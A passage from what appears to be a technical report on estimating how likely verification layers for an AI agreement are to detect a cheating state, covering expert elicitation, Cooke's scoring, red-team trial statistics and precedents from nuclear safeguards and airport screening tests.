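AI may shorten the useful life of these estimates by making flaws easier to find. The five hardware schemes in the table that failed lasted two, two, three, four and two years in order of launch. This shows no clear acceleration, but all five failed before 2026, so the table can't settle the matter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.7 months, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Such tasks differ from finding a new flaw in a chip, and physical attacks still need someone to build a device and reach the server. Designers can also use the same models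 to find flaws before launch.

If AI doubled the break rate, the chance of a new attestation scheme lasting three years would fall from 41% to (19/25)⁶, or 19%. With the same assumed values for d₁ and d₀, the starting detection probability would fall from 49% to 33%.

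## Eliciting detection probabilities from experts

A starting estimate based on past failures leaves out most details specific to a layer, such as whether the verifier checks each chip's identity or who guards the servers. People who build, attack or inspect such systems can judge these details. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining their probability estimates and how uncertain they are about them.

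*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes the problems a nuclear-safety project had when it elicited probabilities without enough structure. The project first relied on in-house experts and its own staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised the results. It then recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, trained them to judge probabilities, questioned them individually and documented their answers. Reviewers responded much more favourably to the second set of results, which contained about 1,000 probability distributions. Their approval shows that the process was more credible, but not that the estimates were more accurate.

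### The procedure

The main protocols share most of these steps:

1. Choose the experts and train them in the protocol and in judging probabilities.
2. State the assumptions. The experts receive the specification of the violation, the evidence so far and a list of working assumptions, which they may dispute.
3. Split the question into parts that an expert can judge.
4. Obtain each expert's percentiles privately. The 5th percentile is a value that the expert thinks the true one has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50th and 95th work the same way.
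5. Have the experts exchange reasons.
6. Let them revise their answers privately.
7. Aggregate the answers into one distribution.
8. Document the questions, the answers before and after discussion, the reasons, and each expert's interests.

The hardest part of elicitation is splitting the question well. The five-step chain from a sign to a finding is a natural way to split it, and narrower questions are usually easier to answer. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers don't describe a coherent scenario. A detailed breakdown can also leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the whole question.

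One remedy is to ask experts about a specific evasion route. *A Framework for Nuclear Facility Safeguard Evaluation* (Iamsumang, 2010) does this for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, using expert estimates of the chance that a given tactic, such as substituting dummy material, would get past a neutron counter. The equivalent for chip attestation would be to ask separately about a stolen signing key, altered software and a replaced chip.

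### Choosing the panel

Pilat's *Implementation of the PR&PP Methodology*, a guide to formal elicitation for nuclear systems, recommends four to six experts and a facilitator. Pilat says the experts should cover the relevant specialisms and have enough standing to persuade officials who may not understand the method. He also recommends geopolitical diversity and, for American decision makers, a range of political views, so that nobody can dismiss the result as partisan.

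A panel on an AI verification layer needs at least designers, attackers and inspectors. Each group knows something the others don't, and each has reasons to lean one way:

- Designers know the layer's internals, including weaknesses they have not published. Their reputations and often their sales depend on its working, and they have mostly tested it against attacks they thought of themselves.
- Attackers know how similar products failed. They gain attention from dramatic breaks, and some sell security testing. Success in the laboratory may also lead them to underrate the difficulty of attacking a working data centre.
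- Inspectors know how sites, staff and follow-up behave in practice. Their agency's standing depends on people believing that inspections work, although an agency seeking a larger budget has the opposite incentive.

Excluding every expert with a stake in the result would leave few people who understand the layer. It is better to publish those interests and report the estimates by role, so that readers can see whether all the high estimates came from the designers.

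### The Los Alamos study

The closest precedent for eliciting a detection probability comes from nuclear safeguards. Around 2000, the IAEA was preparing safeguards that would directly address undeclared activities for the first time. American researchers had built a method for evaluating the proposed safeguards, but it required detection probabilities that nobody could measure. *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities* (Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbro, 2002) describes how a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to elicit these probabilities from experts.

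The team ran three elicitations between September 2000 and April 2002. These covered sixteen segments of the paths a state might take to acquire material for a weapon, chosen to include easier and harder cases. The experts assessed information analysis, in which the IAEA searches open sources and its other information for signs of undeclared work.

Each expert received instructions, papers on elicitation and on information analysis, a questionnaire and a set of assumptions to criticise. The questionnaire asked whether the list of signs was complete, how likely each sign was to appear in the IAEA's data, and how likely the agency was to recognise it and follow it up. It asked which signs a state could suppress through concealment, deception or denial of access, and how effective a measure would remain if the state only partly defeated it. It also asked whether the measures worked independently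 of one another, whether the signs would persist, and whether people who knew of the activity might talk.

The experts answered in writing. The team then sent them a draft report showing where their answers agreed and differed, and asked for fuller reasons. At the end of each elicitation, the experts met in Washington to settle their remaining disagreements and reached consensus on nearly all the values. The 2002 paper does not include the values, so readers cannot compare them with what the IAEA later found.

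The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had read the same package and the final meeting was meant to resolve their differences. The values also depended on the generous assumptions that the IAEA collected information according to best practice and that every follow-up was fully effective. The experts challenged the second assumption, and if any follow-up failed, the chance of a finding would be lower than the elicited value.

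In the third elicitation, the experts gave broadly similar detection probabilities for three generic states. Technical and industrial capability made the largest difference, because a state that can make more for itself leaves fewer traces in trade. Political system appeared to matter less. The experts thought democracies could also keep programmes secret, especially when a national-security goal had broad support.

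When asked how detection changes with time, the experts doubted that a long-running activity becomes steadily more likely to be detected. An activity that has gone undetected for a while will probably remain so unless the signs it produces or its security change. The power-meter simulations showed a similar pattern. An elicitor should therefore ask for the probability of detection by each of several dates rather than extrapolate from one answer to a longer period.

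### Turning several answers into one

The Los Alamos team aimed for consensus. Other protocols differ mainly in how they use discussion and how they arrive at the final figure:

| Protocol | After the first private answers | Final figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts see an anonymous summary of answers and reasons, then revise, often more than once | Usually the panel's mean or median | Answers can converge without new evidence |
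| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | A facilitator leads an open discussion | One distribution that the group thinks a rational, impartial observer would hold | A persuasive expert can sway the group |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Experts discuss their answers, then revise them privately | Usually an average of the revised answers | Good and poor judges count equally |
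| Cooke's classical model | Experts also answer questions whose true answers the analyst knows | An average weighted by performance on those questions | Suitable questions may be scarce |

IDEA suits detection estimates well because its discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement. To reduce overconfidence, each expert also gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Analysts can also combine the protocols, for example by running IDEA's discussion and then applying Cooke's weights.

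### Cooke's scores

Cooke's model tests experts on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the two scores. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let N be the number of questions and sᵢ the share of true answers that fell in interval i. The mismatch is:

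R = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least R. For a large enough N, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the answers fit the expert's stated uncertainty better.

An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the second score rewards concentration. If rᵢ is the share of the whole possible range that interval i covers, the information score for one question is:

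I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

This assumes that the analyst treats all values in the range as equally likely before hearing from the experts. Each expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. Calibration scores usually affect the weights more than information scores do because they vary far more between experts.

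Cooke compared ways of combining experts' answers in 33 professional studies conducted since 2006, on subjects from invasive carp to flight-crew error. One method, harmonic weighting, is equivalent to averaging the experts' percentiles. It had the best combined score in only four studies. In 18, its stated uncertainty failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, and in nine of those it also failed at the 0.1% level. An analyst should therefore average the experts' probabilities for each possible value rather than their medians and limits.

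In the same comparison, performance weights produced more concentrated distributions than equal weights, and the accuracy of performance weights improved as the number of calibration questions rose. But Cooke scored each combination on the same questions used to set the performance weights, which gives those weights an advantage. Cross-validation removes this advantage by setting the weights on some of the questions and scoring the result on the others. Cooke reviews discrepancies in past cross-validation studies. The 33-study comparison can't show how well the weights would carry over to new questions, so it is prudent to publish the equal-weight result too.

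### Three experts on chip attestation

Suppose a designer, an attacker and an inspector estimate the chance that attestation reveals the training run in the example case. All three know that a published attack breaks the H100's protections. They differ on whether the government could use it across the site for 90 days unnoticed. The designer thinks checks on each chip's identity would expose the attempt, the attacker thinks they would not, and the inspector is unsure how closely anyone would watch the servers. Each has answered 20 calibration questions. All the figures are invented.

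| | Designer | Attacker | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 40%, 70%, 90% | 2%, 10%, 40% | 5%, 35%, 80% |
| Mean estimate | 66.5% | 17.5% | 39.5% |
| True answers in each interval (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 3, 8, 6, 3 | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 1, 10, 8, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.092 | 0.567 | 0.974 |
| Information score on this question | 0.409 | 0.881 | 0.113 |
| Equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
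| Performance weight | 6% | 77% | 17% |

For the designer, six of the 20 true answers fell outside the 90% ranges, where two would be ideal. The mismatch is:

R = 2[3 ln(3/1) + 8 ln(8/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 3 ln(3/1)] = 6.43

A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly 9.2% of the time. The designer's percentiles divide the range from zero to 100% into shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the information score is:

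I = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.409

The attacker receives the largest weight even though the inspector is better calibrated, because the inspector's range is so wide. (This is the version of Cooke's model that uses the information score for each question separately. Another version uses an average across questions.)

With equal weights, the combined detection probability is 41%, with a 90% credible range of 3% to 87%. With performance weights and no cut-off, it is 24%, with a range of 2% to 77%. A cut-off just above the designer's calibration score would exclude the designer and lower the estimate to 21%.

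The weights depend on the calibration questions as well as on the experts. If a different set of questions had swapped the designer's and inspector's calibration scores, the performance-weighted estimate would have been 39%. An analyst should choose the questions before seeing anyone's estimates, and have someone outside the panel check that the questions don't favour one profession.

### Recent elicitations on AI risk

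Researchers have run several elicitations on AI since 2025, though none of those described here concerns verification layers. In the largest, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three Delphi rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

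That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. Adding experts would narrow it without making the opinion more accurate, so it should not be used as a credible range for the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

A much smaller pilot used a question closer to the kind a verifier would ask. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, then described the hardest test task the model could solve. For each of five tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to study and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Their estimates rose to 30–35%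 for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Of the 20 people invited to the pilot, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. The two discussion groups' answers also differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, according to a later analysis. A panel this small could easily have produced a different figure with different members. Giving everyone the same 25% figure may also have pulled their answers towards it, and showing experts a reference-class prior carries the same risk.

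A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), elicited estimates from nine experts in two rounds. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Forecasters and specialists

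If specialists disagree or have conflicts of interest, forecasters with good records on other questions might be a better choice. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) brought the two groups together in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear-policy experts, country specialists and other researchers. The participants estimated the chance that an invented crisis would escalate from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. They discussed their reasons but kept their estimates private.

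The estimates varied enormously. In one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest probabilities of an attack differed by about twenty orders of magnitude. Participants' area of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was, whereas earlier studies had found specialists more pessimistic than forecasters. The workshops can't show which group was more accurate because none of the crises happened.

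Part of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance estimates a one in 100,000 chance of all five, while someone who gives each step 1% estimates one in 10 billion. Disagreement about layered verification grows in the same way. If one expert gives each of four independent layers a 10% chance of a miss and another gives 30%, their estimates of the chance that all four miss differ by a factor of 81.

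The participants were also more confident in their estimates than in discussion, where they stressed how hard it was to foresee the path of a crisis. Their estimates implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the path each thought most likely, yet they disagreed about which path that was, favouring between five and eight different ones for each scenario. Experts on a verification panel could likewise give similar detection probabilities while assuming different evasion routes, so the elicitor should also ask each expert which route they have in mind.

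Kwong and colleagues regret using a different pair of countries at each workshop, which made the results hard to compare. They also report that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and they did not ask for uncertainty ranges because the task was already difficult. They suggest testing a version in which participants share and debate their estimates, but warn that any agreement could come from social pressure.

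### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a model five expert roles and asked it to predict how well various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity tests. Predictions from the two leading models they used, both from 2025, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores. But the models' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

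This was an easier task than estimating an untested layer, because the model was given the scores of similar agents. On one test, its largest error came where it had to predict a score higher than any it had been given. The simulated experts were also not independent, so five of them add much less information than five people would. They were all one model playing different roles, and their answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and only 0.5 points after.

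Comparisons with human panels also give reason for caution. In the nine-expert cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts matched people closely on probabilities but often gave lower estimates of quantities and showed less uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that using AI systems to estimate AI risks is circular and that policymakers may distrust the result even when it is accurate. An inspected state would have reason to reject figures from a model built by a company in a rival state.

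Language models may be more useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it. In one reproduced study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted the size of a payment when one is made, but four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, and rewording the question largely removed the error. Human experts had made similar mistakes in the malware pilot and the Carnegie workshops.

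### Experts who have never seen a cheater

No expert has watched a state try to evade an AI agreement, so the calibration questions must come from other fields. An expert who answers those questions well may still misjudge how likely a verification technology is to detect evasion.

Choosing the questions carefully reduces the problem. A panel on attestation could estimate how long certain security products lasted before someone broke them, how quickly owners installed fixes, or how often inspectors noticed altered equipment. The answers should be unpublished or obscure, because a well-read expert could remember the famous cases. Such questions test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge about security, but not whether they know what a government would do in secret.

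An analyst can also check whether experts respond properly to evidence. Lorenz and Fritz propose that any reliable source of estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and should change its estimates when relevant evidence is added or removed. A source that fails either test should be ruled out, but passing both does not prove it reliable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a different check. A cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve of the paper's probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is very little evidence, but the check takes little effort and would suit a panel on verification.

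The objection is still strong for weaknesses that the whole panel overlooks. If no expert has thought of an evasion route, performance weights cannot correct for it, and agreement among the experts may only make the estimate look safer. The analyst can widen the combined range to allow for such omissions, or keep the experts' answers separate, as methods based on imprecise probabilities do.

Without elicited estimates, officials would still have to decide how far to rely on each layer, and their reasons would be harder to examine. Pilat and colleagues treated their values as initial estimates that the IAEA could test and adjust as it gained experience.

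## Inferring detection probability from a few red-team trials

Red-team trials are one way to check an initial estimate. In each trial, a team plays the cheater and tries to get past a layer, and the result is either a detection or a miss. These results are easy to count but harder to interpret, because trials are expensive and usually few, and nobody taking part is really cheating.

### How much ten trials can show

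Suppose a layer catches the red team in ten trials out of ten. Its true detection probability, d, could still be well below 100%, since a mediocre layer sometimes has a lucky run. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of detection, the chance of ten detections is d¹⁰. The lower 95% confidence bound is the value of d at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

d¹⁰ = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74

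The verifier can then claim with 95% confidence that the layer detects at least 74% of attempts like those in the trials. Someone who always calculated the bound this way would set it too high at most 5% of the time.

For a stronger claim, the number of trials needed without a miss is:

n = ln 0.05 / ln d

Showing that d is at least 90% takes 29 trials with no misses, 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 299. One miss in ten trials lowers the bound on d from 74% to 61%. With one miss, showing that d is at least 90% takes 46 trials instead of 29.

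In the 90-day example, running 29 full-length trials one after another at a single site would take more than seven years. The verifier could use several sites at once or shorten the trials, but shorter trials require an assumption about how the detection rate changes over time.

### Combining trials with a prior

Beta-binomial updating combines the trial results with what the estimator knew beforehand, which a confidence bound ignores. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes prior beliefs about an unknown probability d. Its density is proportional to d^(a−1)(1 − d)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). For a given d, the chance of s detections and m misses is proportional to d^s(1 − d)^m. Multiplying the prior density by this chance adds the exponents, so each detection adds one to a, each miss adds one to b, and the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + m).

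A uniform prior, which treats every value of d as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). Ten detections in ten trials turn it into Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 11/12, or 92%, and a 90% credible range from 76% to almost 100%.

This calculation assumes a trial is as informative as a real violation. An estimator who doubts that can count each trial as a fraction w of a real case, which gives Beta(a + ws, b + wm). If w is 0.3, ten detections with no misses count as three detections. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior is then Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 80% and a 90% range of 47% to 99%.

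The prior matters as much as the discount. For chip attestation in the example case, the record of broken hardware gave a starting estimate of 20%. A Beta(1, 4) prior has that mean and counts for as much as about five trials.

| Prior | Mean before the trials | After ten detections, full weight | After ten detections, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| Record of broken hardware, Beta(1, 4) | 20% | 73% | 50% |

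Two analysts could agree on every trial result and still report detection probabilities of 92% and 50%, so each should publish the prior and the discount along with the estimate.

### Repeated trials by one team

Ten trials by the same team are not independent. The team brings the same skills, tools and tactics each time, so if it overlooked a weakness in the first trial, it will probably overlook it in the tenth. The people operating the layer may also learn what the team tends to do.

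Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two trials by the same team. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first. Correlated results average out more slowly than independent ones. If each team runs g of the n trials, the effective number of independent trials is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.26, ten trials by one team are worth three independent ones. Correlation alone can therefore justify a discount of 0.3, before anyone considers whether the exercise was realistic. More trials help very little, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is just under four. More teams help a great deal. Suppose a layer detects all 30 attempts in a series of trials, again with ρ at 0.26:

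| Who runs the 30 trials | Effective number of trials | Approximate lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 teams, one trial each | 30 | 90% |
| 6 teams, five trials each | 14.7 | 82% |
| 1 team, 30 trials | 3.5 | 43% |

Analysts cannot estimate ρ from trials that all ended in detection, because the outcomes do not vary. They have to use a value from other trials with mixed results, or assume one and show how the estimated detection probability changes with it.

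### Field Test FT-34

In 1967 the United States tested whether inspectors could confirm the destruction of nuclear weapons, as part of a proposal that it and the Soviet Union each dismantle some. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the exercise, called FT-34, which ran from June to October at four American nuclear plants. Eight teams of two or four inspectors, almost all serving military officers, examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. They had to call each one real or fake, with differing degrees of access:

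| What inspectors could examine | Fakes recognised | Real weapons wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon, with its size and weight | 3% | 15% |
| Also the view through opened access doors, and Geiger-counter readings | 40% | 10% |
| Also photographs, neutron counts and gamma-ray spectra | 53% | 8% |
| Also X-ray plates | 62% | 5% |

Because the test included real weapons, it measured false alarms as well as detections. At the lowest level of access, inspectors called real weapons fake five times as often as they called fake weapons fake, so a judgment that a weapon was fake was evidence that it was real. The agency thought that some inspectors had been guessing. It concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the dismantling process to be reasonably certain. But the number of classified details exposed rose with access, from 34 at the lowest level to 112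 at the highest.

The designers made four types of fake. They expected inspectors to catch three of them at successively higher levels of access, and the fourth to pass every level. The percentages, including the 62%, therefore depend partly on the mix of fakes. A state choosing its own evasion route would presumably use only the fourth type, so the 62% doesn't estimate how often inspectors would catch a real cheater. Estimating that requires the result for each type rather than the average.

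Inspectors did far worse in the laboratory, where they checked the purity and composition of uranium and plutonium from the weapons. The laboratories belonged to the host, whose staff secretly switched materials or altered instruments in 187 of 504 sample operations. Inspectors caught seven of these evasions, or 4%, mostly because equipment failed or the staff made mistakes. The evasions improved as the test went on, and the last inspectors, three professional laboratory scientists, caught none.

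If the 187 attempts were independent, the upper 95% bound on the detection probability would be about 7%, but they were not, because staff repeatedly used a small set of tricks on the same inspectors. Even so, the result is a serious warning for the example case, where the inspected state is also the host. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory under their complete control.

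### Covert tests at American airports

The ABC News article *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that airport screeners had failed to stop mock explosives or banned weapons in 67 of 70 covert tests. It attributed the figure to officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. Stopping 3 of 70 implies a detection probability of about 4%, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11% if the tests were independent.

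Fishel and colleagues wrote of specialist red teams at dozens of airports, but the inspector general, Roth (2015), said in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress, that auditors without special knowledge or training had run the tests at eight airports. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across airports. The figures were classified, so he neither confirmed nor corrected the 67 of 70.

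If untrained auditors usually evaded detection, skilled attackers would presumably do at least as well, and 4% would be a generous estimate of the chance of detecting them. If specialists ran the tests, the figure would be less informative about ordinary attackers.

In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, objected that the tests covered "only a discrete segment" of its capabilities. Roth said his auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole, including its technology, procedures and staff. Both can be right, because the checkpoint is one layer of security and intelligence work may stop an attacker before the airport. But the tests can't support TSA's further claim that the wider system remained effective, because they did not measure the other layers.

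The same agency's routine tests show how an organisation can overrate itself. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. At most of these airports, screeners performed worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones.

TSA then redesigned its testing, but the problem persisted. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared detection rates across about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In each six-month period, teams sent by headquarters found lower detection rates at checkpoints than the airports' own teams did, and the gap was larger than TSA's standard allowed. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because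 the testers kept using the same bag. Running thousands of tests reduced the random error in the airports' own figures but didn't make them accurate.

### Choosing and defending the discount

The airport results expose a limitation of w, which reduces the amount of evidence but does not correct a bias. If a layer detects the red team in all 1,000 easy trials, counting each as 0.3 of a trial still gives a mean of 99.7%. The estimate would have very little uncertainty, even though it might not apply to a capable state.

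A better method when bias is the main worry is to estimate the chance, q, that the trials represent real violations at all. If they don't, the estimator falls back on the prior:

mean of d = q × (mean after the trials) + (1 − q) × (mean before the trials)

With a uniform prior and q at 50%, ten detections in ten trials give an estimate of 71%, and 1,000 in 1,000 give only 75%, because more successful trials don't reduce the doubt about realism. An estimator could use n_eff to account for repeated trials by one team and q to account for realism, rather than combining the two judgements in a single discount.

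Detections and misses may also deserve different weights. Detecting a weak red team is weak evidence because a stronger team might still succeed, but a miss should count in full because a stronger team would probably get through too. Suppose a weak team's ten trials produce eight detections and two misses. With a uniform prior, counting every trial as 0.3 of a trial gives an estimated detection probability of 68%. Counting each detection as 0.3 and each miss in full lowers the estimate to 53%. If the red team had help that no real cheater would have, such as the verifier's passwords, the misses are the weaker evidence and the detections should count in full.

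No formula gives w or q. The best evidence comes from layers that two kinds of team have tested, as at the airports. In-house and headquarters teams there got very similar results on checked baggage but not at checkpoints, so the right correction varied even within one agency. The detection rates are classified, so nobody without access to them can use them to calculate a general correction. The airport results still justify treating a developer's own trials with more suspicion than an outsider's.

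An estimator can defend a discount by listing every difference between the trial and the specified violation, such as the cheater's budget, access and time, and saying which way each would push the result. Fixing the discount before the trials prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the outcome. It also helps to report the estimate across the plausible range of w, because the choice can matter a lot. With a uniform prior and ten detections in ten trials, raising w from 0.1 to 1 raises the mean from 67% to 92%. If a decision depends on where in that range the true detection probability lies, better trials are worth paying for.

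### Exercises that demonstrate procedures

Large inspection exercises can be impressive without revealing much about detection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) prepares to inspect places where a state may have secretly tested a nuclear weapon. IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the organisation's exercise in Jordan that year took four years to prepare and involved 150 tonnes of equipment and more than 200 experts. Afterwards, the organisation's head said it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion.

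His claim also relied on a worldwide network of monitoring stations. One exercise provides at most one trial of inspections. If it counts as a complete success, the lower 95% bound on detection probability is 5%, and the mean estimate rises from 50% under a uniform prior to 67%.

The organisation held an earlier exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, which announced a third. The third exercise later moved to Namibia, with dates of 10 October to 20 November 2026 (Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, 2026). *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* (Summers) describes a plan for about 250 participants and an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Even if all three exercises counted as fair trials and complete successes, the lower bound on detection probability would be only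 37%.

There are also reasons to give them less than full weight. Summers (2025), in *OSI Integrated Field Exercise*, says the main aim is to "test and demonstrate" the inspectors' capability. These purposes can conflict, because a good test should be able to produce results that embarrass its organisers. The CTBTO conference abstract *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) acknowledges that some artificiality is unavoidable, in part because the organisers have time to select the location.

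Britain and Norway have jointly practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification* (2014) cites their work as proof that a state with nuclear weapons and one without them can collaborate successfully on the problem. That is useful when designing an inspection, but it leaves a and b unchanged because successful collaboration is not a count of deceptions attempted and caught.

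### Planning trials that can support an estimate

Most of the faults in these exercises have practical remedies, and the TSA office that redesigned its covert tests after 2015 adopted several. A plan for trials of an AI verification layer should include at least the following:

- **Blind operators.** The people running the layer should not know when a trial is happening. The TSA office told local managers only moments before a test, tested different checkpoints simultaneously, and left after one round because word spreads.
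- **Innocent cases.** Operators should also face compliant activity that looks suspicious, so that the trials measure false alarms.
- **Realistic resources.** The red team needs the time, money and access in the specification. In FT-34, plant employees carried out the evasions, much as a host state's staff would. For the example case, the team should control the data centre and have months to prepare.
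- **Varied teams and methods.** The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) advised the Pentagon to test monitoring continuously against "differing, creative and adaptive proliferators". TSA's other testing office fell short of this. Only one of its 30 scenarios for 2017 used the expedited screening lanes, although the agency's own risk assessment had listed 20 ways to attack through them.
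- **Rules fixed in advance.** The plan should state how many trials there will be, when they may stop early, and which results the analysts may exclude.
- **Published misses.** The report should give every attempt and every miss, including those from abandoned trials.

Stopping rules matter because a developer who keeps testing for long enough can obtain almost any record. Suppose a layer detects 70% of attempts and its developer tests it until it makes ten detections in a row, which takes about 115 trials on average. Reported alone, those ten trials would give an estimated detection probability of 92%. If the developer reports every trial, the beta calculation is valid whatever the reason for stopping, but the confidence bounds given earlier are still invalid because they assume a fixed number of trials.

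A developer may reasonably repair the layer after a miss. The repaired layer is a new one and needs a new count, but the old miss remains relevant to the prior as part of the record of how often such layers fail.

Publishing misses could help a cheater, and Roth agreed that TSA was right to classify its detailed results. A compromise is to publish the test design, the number of attempts, the number of misses and the stage at which each miss occurred, but keep the evasion method secret. GAO (2008) recommended that TSA record the causes of failed tests, and by 2016 TSA had a tool for noting which screening task had gone wrong and why. An equivalent tool for an AI layer would record which step failed in the chain from a sign to a finding.

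A weakness may remain long after testers report it. TSA's testers submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process from 2015 onwards, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. An estimator should raise a detection probability only after new trials of the repaired layer, not when the developer announces a repair.

### Tests of AI verification so far

In 2025, Baker and colleagues called for pilot programmes and for red teaming by companies and intelligence agencies or through a public NIST contest. Some adversarial work is relevant to the layers in the example case, including published attacks on the H100's protections and 2026 power-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. Of these, only the simulations give a detection rate.

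That rate was 87% over a day against the best disguise. Treating the 200 simulated runs as independent trials gives a 90% range of about 83% to 91%. But one group wrote the simulation, the detector and the disguise, so the runs resemble repeated attempts by a single team. With ρ at 0.26, they provide less information than four independent trials would. A uniform prior then gives an estimate of 74%, with a range of 42% to 96%. Another thousand runs of the same disguise would hardly change that range, but a second team with its own disguises would roughly double the effective number of trials.

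## Allowing for a cheater who adapts to the tests

A second team's disguises would matter even more if one of them worked better than anything the first team tried, because a cheater could use that one every time. A static test uses a fixed set of cases, so its result is an average over the cases the tester included. An adaptive adversary studies the layer and, if it cheats at all, takes the evasion route with the lowest detection probability.

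### The average and the worst case

Suppose a layer faces five evasion routes, and the detection probability for each is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A test that uses the routes equally often will give 0.5 on average. The lowest of the five probabilities exceeds some value x only if all five do, which has a chance of (1 − x)⁵. Integrating this over x gives the expected minimum:

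E[min] = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)⁵ dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

With k routes, the expected minimum is 1/(k + 1), so it falls to 9% with ten routes while the average stays at 50%.

The gap depends on how much the detection probabilities differ between routes. If the five probabilities lie between 0.6 and 1 instead, the average is 0.8 and the expected minimum is 0.67. If the layer works equally well against every route, there is no gap.

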